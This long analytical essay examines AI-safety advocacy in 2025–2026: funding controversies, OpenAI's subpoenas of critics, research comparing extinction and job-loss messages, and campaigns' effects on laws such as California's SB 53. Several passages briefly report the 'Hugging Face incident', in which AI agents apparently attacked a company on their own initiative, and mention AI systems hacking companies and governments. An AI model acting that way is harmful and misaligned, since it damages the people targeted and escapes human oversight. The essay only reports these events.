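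The critics are right that far more money goes to AI safety than to work on discrimination. But this funding diverts money from that work only if the donors would otherwise have paid for it, and Jaan Tallinn, who has worried about extinction for many years, probably would not have.

#### Legislators and officials

Staff time is harder to trace. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, "potentially boxing out other worries". An office with one AI adviser will probably hear most about the issues that adviser considers important.

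Yet President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month fits the critics' account better, since three of its four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments could better deal with the other harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political energy is now focused on hypothetical systems, citing Britain's AI Security Institute, but accepts that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

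#### Journalists

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his warning was widely reported. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that reporters assumed people who build AI must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", who says the coverage confines critics to a "sceptics box".

The critics still reached the public, however. In the two months after the resignation, AI Now's staff appeared in the New York Times and WIRED and on C-SPAN. On 19 October AI Now co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke. Coxon's warning may have taken space from other stories about AI, or may have made editors want more of them. To find out, someone would have to count those stories before and after the warning.

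### Allies on the street

In London the two causes have worked together. In February 2026 PauseAI UK held a joint march with Pull the Plug, whose supporters included people angry about AI's present harms. The march was far larger than PauseAI UK's earlier protests, so activists for different causes evidently don't have to compete for a fixed number of protesters. The two groups have since distanced themselves from each other over tactics, not over which harms matter more. But it is much easier to march together than to agree on which bill a legislature should take up first.

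*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds that people on the two sides support many of the same policies and distrust the companies for similar reasons. It traces much of their disagreement to how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI. More data on whether one issue takes attention from another would not settle this, because someone who considers loss of control negligibly likely will think an hour spent on it is wasted even if the hour was taken from nothing else, while someone who puts the likelihood at 10% will think an hour is far too little.

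Events can shift opinion on that question, and some writers on the left changed their minds after the summer of 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* tells readers to be afraid of AI and "regulate aggressively". Others, such as Lennard (2026), did not change their minds. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, which she published in the week of Dario Amodei's essay, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI in war.

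### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex": the money

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors connected with effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His charge combines claims about the source of the money, its purpose, and the truth of the warnings.

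The sum is plausible for AI safety as a whole, given what Moskovitz's foundation alone spends. But most of the campaign groups have received little of it, and ControlAI openly complains about that. Bankman-Fried is a poor example because FTX collapsed in November 2022, before PauseAI or ControlAI existed.

Sacks has a better case about influence that the public doesn't see, such as the fellows in Congress. Another example is Tarbell, which places journalists in newsrooms for up to two years and pays their salaries, partly with money from Moskovitz's foundation. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account, lists NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian among the hosts. Readers should be able to see who pays a reporter when she writes about companies that her funder worries about, even though the funding doesn't make her stories false and newspapers have few people who understand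 AI.

If this money had created the public's distrust, people should mainly fear what the donors fear, but they don't. The Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Hoes and Gilardi found much the same in 2024. Donors have helped bring extinction risk to politicians' attention, but they can hardly have created the public's more common worries.

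The industry pays for persuasion too. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link a super PAC associated with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to several disguised social media accounts, which mocked its opponents with lewd memes. One called itself "Doomers are dumb". (Johnston runs The Midas Project, a watchdog that often criticises OpenAI, so he is not a neutral reporter.)

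### The motive: would new rules favour Anthropic?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to protect established companies from competition. In August 2026 he called a proposed regulator that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), which takes his side, collects these remarks. Industry-backed super PACs also say that the safety movement's rules would favour Anthropic.

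Moskovitz and Tallinn have a conflict of interest because they were early investors in Anthropic. A rule that helped the company would make them richer, or give them more to donate. That is a good reason to examine what their grantees ask for, but it doesn't show that the investment explains the grants. Both men could have invested in Anthropic because they already worried about AI and thought it was the most careful company.

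Whether Anthropic would gain depends on what a campaign demands. A pause or a ban on superintelligence would stop Anthropic's most important work along with other developers', and the people who ask for one treat Anthropic as an opponent. Protesters have held a hunger strike outside its offices.

Sacks's argument is strongest on testing before release. If a test cost $5 million and took three months, Anthropic could easily pay and wait, while a start-up might run out of money. But Google and OpenAI could pay just as easily, and Sacks names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter of the regulator. The danger is that testing would favour all the large companies, not Anthropic in particular. A legislature can reduce that danger by exempting small firms. California's SB 53, which Encode sponsored, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

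Anthropic also can't count on controlling a regulator. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it had to block everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Sacks defended the government. After this, Anthropic has less reason than most companies to assume that officials with power over model releases will use that power against its rivals.

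### The truth: does the science support the predictions?

Sacks argued in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He said doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave all others behind, whereas the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking each other. This was a fair point against one scenario, but it doesn't show that anyone could control a much more capable system, and close competition may tempt companies to take more risks.

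Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, goes further. In Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he calls the belief a "doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality. Calling people a cult doesn't test their argument, but other critics have made more specific objections:

- Nobody can derive the probabilities. When an Anthropic researcher says the risk is above 10%, he is guessing about systems that don't exist. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable".
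- The routes to extinction are vague or face known obstacles. Coxon admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, found that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards, though this could change if militaries let AI into the chain of decisions.
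- Present methods may not lead to AGI. AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it.

The survey is the weakest of these arguments against campaigning. It came out before the agents of 2026, and its respondents judged whether one method would lead to AGI, not whether AGI would be dangerous if some method did. Surveys can also support the campaigners. In an older one that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That figure is also a guess, so it can show that many experts take the danger seriously, but not how large the danger is.

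The objection about probabilities is correct, and campaigners who quote a percentage as if someone had measured it deserve the criticism. It applies equally to a critic who says the risk is practically zero. Nobody has data on how often superintelligence destroys its makers, so the argument has to rest on which steps are possible and what could stop them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends this approach. The article, by long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

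Sacks has not been consistent. In May 2025 he called AI that "grows beyond our control" a legitimate worry, but said others had hyped it beyond the evidence. He has since said his biggest worry is a company training a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He was referring to Anthropic, but a ControlAI campaigner could say nearly the same about every AI company.

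### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also suspected a hidden donor. In 2025 it was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from restructuring along more conventional for-profit lines. As part of its defence, it sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the plan or OpenAI's conduct, including Encode, The Midas Project, FLI and Ekō.

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered one of OpenAI's subpoenas to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. OpenAI sought information about any contact with Musk, which was relevant to the case, and documents about SB 53, a bill that was still before California's legislature and had no obvious connection with the lawsuit. Calvin said the demands covered his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said OpenAI had in effect asked The Midas Project for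 a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had talked to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI was entitled to ask who was behind it. He said subpoenas were a normal part of a lawsuit and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk did not fund them. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great", and that saying so might put his career at risk.

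Kwon's question was reasonable, especially for FLI, which Musk had funded. Reuters still listed the Musk Foundation as a supporter of FLI in 2023. But OpenAI could have learned who funded these groups without asking for their conversations with legislators and reporters. People who fear that a company will read their messages may stop talking to its critics, whatever the company intended.

Encode refused to hand over the documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objections. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI completed its restructuring the next month. There is no public evidence that Musk secretly paid Encode or The Midas Project. Johnston said the subpoena still did lasting damage, because insurers that learned of it refused to cover his organisation.

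## Which messages make people act

ControlAI campaigns only on extinction, FLI's advertisements are about work and childhood, and PauseAI has used job losses to draw people in. All three want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so they disagree mainly about which message to start with. People who favour starting with more immediate harms, such as lost jobs, think the public acts only on dangers it can picture in daily life. Those who favour starting with extinction think that people who join over jobs or chatbots will keep campaigning on those issues instead of extinction.

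Researchers have tested rival messages, but they have measured different outcomes. A voter who reads an article about AI may become more worried (concern), tell a pollster that she favours a law (policy support), say she would write to her senator (willingness to act), and finally write the letter (action). Some people drop out at every stage, so a message that raises concern may still produce few letters.

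### Polls find plenty of support but little urgency

FLI published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters to support its Pro-Human AI Declaration, and 69% of respondents favoured prohibiting superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe. The sampling error on a poll of that size is about three percentage points either way, but the wording could easily make a bigger difference. A respondent who looks forward to superintelligence can still say yes if she only wants it checked first. Support would probably have been lower if the question had proposed a permanent ban or mentioned losing ground to China. FLI also had an interest in the answer, and a sponsor can honestly get a favourable result by choosing which question to ask.

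Researchers at King's College London, who had no such campaign to promote, asked more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the British public about a milder policy. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, almost the same share as FLI found for a prohibition. The two polls covered different countries, but if people had firm views on AI policy, a ban should still have had much less support than regulation. Both polls probably measured a general wish for caution.

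Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collected responses to CAIS's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 70% of voters agreed with the statement, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of many surveys, found that opinion also depends on which use of AI a question mentions.

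These polls show that people are worried, but not how much they care compared with other issues, and a voter who sincerely favours a ban can still choose a candidate because of rents. Euronews (2026) reported that seven in ten people in the King's survey were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise says that large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

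Some people act on their worries about AI privately, by using it less, and politicians are unlikely to hear about it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* describes a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, in which the most common reason people gave for using AI less was data privacy and security.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues make the fullest case for starting with near-term harms. They believe the risk of extinction is real, and they want to use everyday worries to create public demand for rules that would also reduce it. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation.

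Talk of extinction may fail to make people act for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they can't. They also underestimate exponential growth, so the idea of AI repeatedly improving itself seems unrealistic. And they engage less with anything they can't relate to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but no one has experience with a superintelligence. Search data fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

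Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since they also threaten everyone yet produced a large protest movement. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. If that is the difference, a real incident could also make the danger from AI easier to imagine.

They tested their argument on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages picked at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Respondents saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling everything very important.

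Messaging about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored well, with little difference between wordings. Messaging about existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the results it was second-worst in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test can't show that any of the 18 messages makes people act. Respondents only said which message they found compelling, although Trippenbach and colleagues describe the test as finding out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The scores are also purely relative. Respondents chose a worst message each time they chose a best one, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had led people to contact a representative.

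Three sentences are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Without it, people would have picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. The result for existential risk is probably more robust, because Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message. But they did not test the theme as ControlAI presents it, in a conversation where a listener can ask questions.

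Their focus groups also raise doubts about whether messages about job losses lead to political action. Participants cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who blames herself for falling behind may find such a message very compelling but respond by taking a course rather than by acting politically.

### A trial of willingness to act

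Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It tested 11 arguments about AI, on subjects from surveillance to biased algorithms. In its Truthout article *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the organisation reports that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, and extinction came last.

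A second-hand summary of the trial gives scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the strongest one. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and the scores don't show how much even the best argument raised willingness. If the environmental argument raised it by half a point on a five-point scale, the extinction argument would have raised it by 0.07 points, and that difference would matter to a campaign. If the environmental argument raised it by only 0.05 points, all 11 arguments had almost no effect and their ranking hardly matters.

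By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing counts as action, but it was easy because people had just been reading about AI and the petition was in front of them. The figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which argument produced the signatures. If each participant read one argument, about 300 people read each, and the share who signed after reading any one of them would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. A sample that size is enough to tell a very strong argument from a very weak one, but not to reliably rank arguments with similar signing rates.

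Messages about jobs did better than messages about extinction in both the trial and the American test. The two studies can't show which message is best, because each left out one that did well in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test a message about the environment, and Social Change Lab seems not to have tested a separate argument about children.

Social Change Lab's research gives three different winners, depending on the question.

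| Question | Issue that came first | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm do people mention most without prompting? | Job losses | Truthout |
| Which issue is most likely to make people see AI as a threat? | Autonomous weapons | Transformer |
| Which issue best predicts willingness to act? | Environmental harm | Truthout |

The trial suggests that the AI issue people worry about most is not the one most likely to start protests. In contrast, the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter on disputes over AI, reported that autonomous weapons cause the most concern and concluded that they were therefore the most likely to start protests. People may be horrified by armed drones but have no idea what to do about them, whereas a data centre needs local permits, so residents know whom to complain to and when.

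The London march of February 2026 is consistent with the trial's results. Many of the marchers who spoke to Transformer brought up data centres and water, partly because the march was supported by Global Action Plan, a group that organised protests against data centres that weekend.

Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This may partly explain why messages about extinction did badly, since people are usually angry at someone, and warnings about superintelligence often describe a machine with no ill will. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* suggests that a symbolic injustice, such as a strike by AI workers, might mobilise the public. But an extinction message can also name people to blame. For example, "These companies are gambling with your children's lives and never asked you" seems more likely to cause anger than a description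 of how an AI might take over. None of these studies seems to have compared these two kinds of message.

The trial's funding is unclear. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) asked for $52,747 for the project on the platform Manifund and had raised nothing with 15 days to go. Nadel directs Social Change Lab, whose funders over the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund. In a Truthout article, the lab urges climate organisers and funders to take note of the results. These ties give the lab some interest in finding that the environmental message ranks first, so an independent replication would be useful. Preregistration limits how far the researchers could have adjusted their analysis afterwards.

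### When people hear more than a sentence

Longer accounts of catastrophe change people's minds. The earliest evidence is an experiment by Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford. She recruited 1,200 Americans using money from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that has funded AI safety work, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a different version of an article explaining that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first version dwelt on the dangers, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

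The best tone depended on what she measured.

| Outcome | Effect of the articles |
|---|---|
| Seeing the risk as high | The fearful article had the largest effect |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | All three raised it, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause | The fearful article had the largest effect |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | The fearful and hopeful articles both raised it slightly |

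The hopeful article did slightly better than the others on regulation, apparently because its readers found it more credible and thought regulation would work. A group that wants a regulator should therefore explain what the regulator could achieve, while PauseAI may do better by appealing to fear.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim that people shut out reminders of death. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which fits that claim, but it still had the largest effect on their intentions. The experiment didn't compare messages about catastrophe with messages about jobs, so it can't show that fear of extinction works better than a message about lost work. It also used only one article for each tone and measured intentions, not actions. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses.

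Kestin and Soares studied a much longer encounter in their Harvard survey. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear MIRI's Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then responded to questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and finally took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Eighty-nine attendees completed both surveys and had responses that could be matched.

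People chose from seven ranges, and the median estimate moved up by one, from a range with a midpoint of 50% to one with a midpoint of 70%. The average rose by only about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved more. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

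Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and the study had no control group. People who came to an evening event for a book with that title weren't typical, and 93% of them already thought extinction risk should be a global priority. After an hour with a persuasive speaker, some may also have given the answer they thought he wanted. Still, the newcomers weren't put off by a long discussion of death. ControlAI's briefings are more like this event than like a single sentence in a survey, so a poor result for extinction in message tests may be weak evidence about how well the briefings work. But the Harvard survey didn't ask anyone to do anything afterwards, so it can't show whether changing people's estimates leads them to write a letter.

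Stories may help too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it more than those about numbers of people, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This gives groups that campaign about chatbots an advantage over those that campaign about extinction, because they can tell the story of a particular child who was harmed.

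### Using the Hugging Face incident as a bridge

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American opinion research firm Engagious, offers a way to combine the two approaches. The firm played scripted messages about AI to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line.

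In late July 2026, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the quotations with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which gave an example of what had seemed like speculation in July. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizeable persuasive effect.

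Engagious therefore recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, then future catastrophes, and ending with specific policies. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that warnings of extinction fail because nobody can relate extinction to anything they know, the incident partly solves that problem. The result also suggests that conservatives won't be moved by a list of company heads who have warned about extinction, which is part of ControlAI's campaign statement.

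But Engagious doesn't show that the order matters, because it apparently never tried putting catastrophe first. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. They dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", said instead that it is "dehumanizing", and admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name the sponsor. People in a focus group also influence each other. The findings are a good source of ideas for a trial, but a campaign shouldn't spend millions based on them alone.

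Participants in the July round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", but not a pause or a ban. A group that wants only testing and incident reports may therefore not need to mention extinction, though ControlAI would consider those policies inadequate.

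Conservatives distrust bureaucracy, so they were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation". FLI's "regulate AI" may be the wrong slogan for conservatives in Iowa or Kentucky. Some conservative men also worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. They might be more receptive to PauseAI's proposed treaty than PauseAI expects.

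### A few committed people or many mild supporters

Groups whose messages start with extinction can reply that these studies measure the wrong people. PauseAI UK's more modest plan needs 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about one in 7,000 people in Britain. The best message for finding those volunteers could leave almost everyone else unmoved.

Suppose a million people see an advertisement about jobs, and 50,000 sign a petition while 100 become regular volunteers. Another million see one about extinction, and 10,000 sign while 500 volunteer. The jobs advertisement would clearly win a message test that counted signatures, but PauseAI UK would get five times as many volunteers from the one about extinction. A trial with 300 people per argument couldn't detect this difference, because at those rates neither message would be likely to produce a single volunteer.

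Some evidence supports this reply. In Johanna's experiment, 9% of those who read the fearful article thought the risk was extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, that is roughly 27 people against six. Readers who rate the risk this highly are the most likely to spend their evenings on the issue, but they barely show in a group average. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that people already in AI safety are unusually able to face this kind of message, and a small organisation can look for more people like them.

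Events in 2026 also brought in people frightened of catastrophe. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action. She joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, then helped disrupt the Nvidia dinner. But so many people heard that news that a surge in volunteers doesn't show that warnings of extinction persuade a larger share of them than another message would. A story about mass redundancies with as much coverage might have brought in more volunteers.

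The other part of the reply is that a softer message recruits people for a different cause. This is a serious problem because the environmental message ranked first in the British trial. Someone who objects to a data centre's water and power use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere or cools it differently, but neither change would make superintelligence less likely. PauseAI's Australian chapter already seems to have many members who care more about other issues than about extinction.

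Trippenbach and colleagues can answer that these people don't need to change their minds. If enough voters care about any part of AI, AI becomes an important political issue, and politicians have a reason to listen to experts about the other parts. This could work for testing and incident reports, which are useful against many harms. It is less likely to work for a ban on superintelligence, because politicians would know that most of the voters who pressed them wanted something else.

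Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many people who join over jobs, children or data centres later become concerned about extinction as well. None of the message tests followed participants long enough to find out. PauseAI could learn a good deal with little effort by asking members what concerns them when they join and again a year later.

### A trial that could settle the question

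Both large comparisons of themes took place before July 2026, so participants had no example of AI agents attacking a company on their own initiative. A new trial should therefore test the extinction message with and without the Hugging Face incident. It could divide people at random into seven groups. Three would read about jobs, children or the environment, a fourth would read an abstract warning about extinction, and a fifth would read the same warning introduced by the incident. A sixth would get Engagious' full sequence, and the seventh would read nothing. Supporters of each approach should write its message, so that nobody can blame a bad result on a poorly written message.

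Every participant could then send a real email to a representative, supporting either a law on chatbots or a prohibition on superintelligence. Offering both would show which cause each message led people to act on. The researchers should contact everyone again after six months to see who is still active and whether those who wanted a prohibition would now settle for the chatbot law.

The trial would have to be large, because few people write to politicians. About 2% of ControlAI's subscribers respond to each request to write. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or nearly 27,000 in all, to distinguish a message that gets 2% of people to write from one that gets 3%. Nadel budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, roughly $8 each. At that price, recruitment would cost about $220,000, less than 3% of FLI's $8 million advertising budget.

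Even this trial would be too small to show which messages produce committed volunteers. Researchers would need around 30,000 people per group to distinguish a rate of one volunteer in 2,000 people from one in 10,000. An advertising campaign can easily reach that many. FLI could randomly assign different advertisements to different counties and count how many people in each join a local group and still attend six months later. Somebody outside the campaign should count them and publish the result, whichever message does best.

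If people who saw the advertisement about jobs wrote in support of a ban as often as those who saw the one about extinction, and stayed involved as long, ControlAI would have little reason to keep avoiding the subject of jobs. If the people who saw the jobs advertisement wrote only in support of the chatbot law, or soon stopped taking part, FLI's larger audience would be much less useful to a campaign for a ban.

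## Whether campaigns change policy

A campaign can win public attention, a lawmaker's signature on a statement, a new bill, a law, and finally the enforcement of that law. The early steps matter least but are the easiest to credit to a campaign. For example, nobody could have signed ControlAI's statement if ControlAI hadn't written it. By the time a governor signs a law, legislators, companies and experts have all worked on it, so it is much harder to say what would have happened without the campaigners.

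| Case | What campaigners did | Furthest step by November 2026 | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK published it | Signatures, then a change by Google | Google's earlier promises |
| California's SB 53 | Encode sponsored it | Law in force | Advice from the governor's own experts |
| Alex Sobel's UK bill | ControlAI drafted it | Bill introduced | AI agents' attacks that summer |
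| Sanders and Casar's US bill | ControlAI had shown Congress its own draft | Bill introduced | Warnings from AI companies and their staff |
| Andy Burnham's AI principles | ControlAI published a letter asking him to act | Attention | Official advice and a cyberattack |
| Local limits on data centres | Residents organised | Voters approved limits | Worries about power and water |

### PauseAI's letter to Google DeepMind

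Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. PauseAI UK argued that this broke Google's safety commitments. In August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by more than 60 British politicians, and TIME covered it. A couple of months later, Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before release.

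PauseAI UK points out the sequence but doesn't claim that the letter caused the change. There are some reasons to think it helped:

- Google changed the practice that had drawn the criticism.
- The change came soon after the letter.
- Giving AISI access costs Google little, so some embarrassment might have been enough.
- Several of the MPs who signed cared enough to speak in a debate on AI safety that December, so Google had reason to expect more questions.

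There are also reasons to doubt it:

- Google had already made public commitments on safety and may have planned to involve AISI next time anyway.
- AISI could ask for access in private, and Google had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the British government.
- In July 2025 Google said it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models.
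- Two models are too few to show a pattern. A company may skip a test for a dull reason, such as a tight schedule.

Suppose Google had a 60% chance of giving AISI access without the letter, and the letter raised this to 80%. Given that Google did grant access, the chance that the letter made the difference is 20 divided by 80, or one in four. If the letter instead raised the chance from 20% to 60%, the result is two in three. The estimate therefore depends mainly on what Google was planning before August. An email showing that Google and AISI had already agreed on access in July would rule out the letter as the cause. A September email in which Google told staff to avoid another story like TIME's would be strong evidence that the letter made the difference.

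At best, the letter got AISI an early look at one model. Google could refuse next time, because no British law requires it to cooperate.

### Speeches and amendments in Parliament

PauseAI UK also proposed the December 2025 debate and helped organise it. It sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Its director, Joseph Miller, believes three MPs used its notes. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In October 2025, a screening in Parliament of a documentary about California's SB 1047 drew only two MPs, one peer and four or five staff.

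Small efforts like these can lead to larger steps in Parliament. Iqbal Mohamed, one of the three MPs, proposed a PauseAI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services. Ben Lake, another of the three, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber on 19 November 2026 (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

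PauseAI UK was only partly responsible for Lake's interest. Before the debate, he cited AI systems that had hacked companies and governments, and a warning an engineer gave when leaving Anthropic. He also spoke of autonomous systems with "the ability to outcompete humanity", which is close to how ControlAI's Andrea Miotti defines superintelligence, so he had probably encountered ControlAI's argument too.

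ControlAI worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on another amendment to the same bill. The amendment would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says more than ten MPs supported it. By the autumn of 2026 the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

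The government still plans to pass the bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers have promised an amendment, described in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but it only commits them to review whether the rules should also cover government services. The bill would provide useful protection against AI-assisted attacks, but neither group asked for these measures.

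### What survived in American state laws

Campaigners have got furthest in the American states, mostly by accepting weaker laws. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53, which he signed that September, contained much the same measures but left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and yearly outside audits.

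The academics supplied a design that the governor could accept, but he had appointed them in response to SB 1047, which campaigners had pushed through the legislature. Encode then sponsored the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. California might have passed something similar without Encode, because the governor had publicly committed to working on the issue. It seems less likely that he would have asked for the academics' advice so soon if SB 1047 had never reached him.

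New York's RAISE Act also became weaker on its way into law. The legislature's version would have stopped developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop that ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The result is close to California's law, although New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois followed with SB 315.

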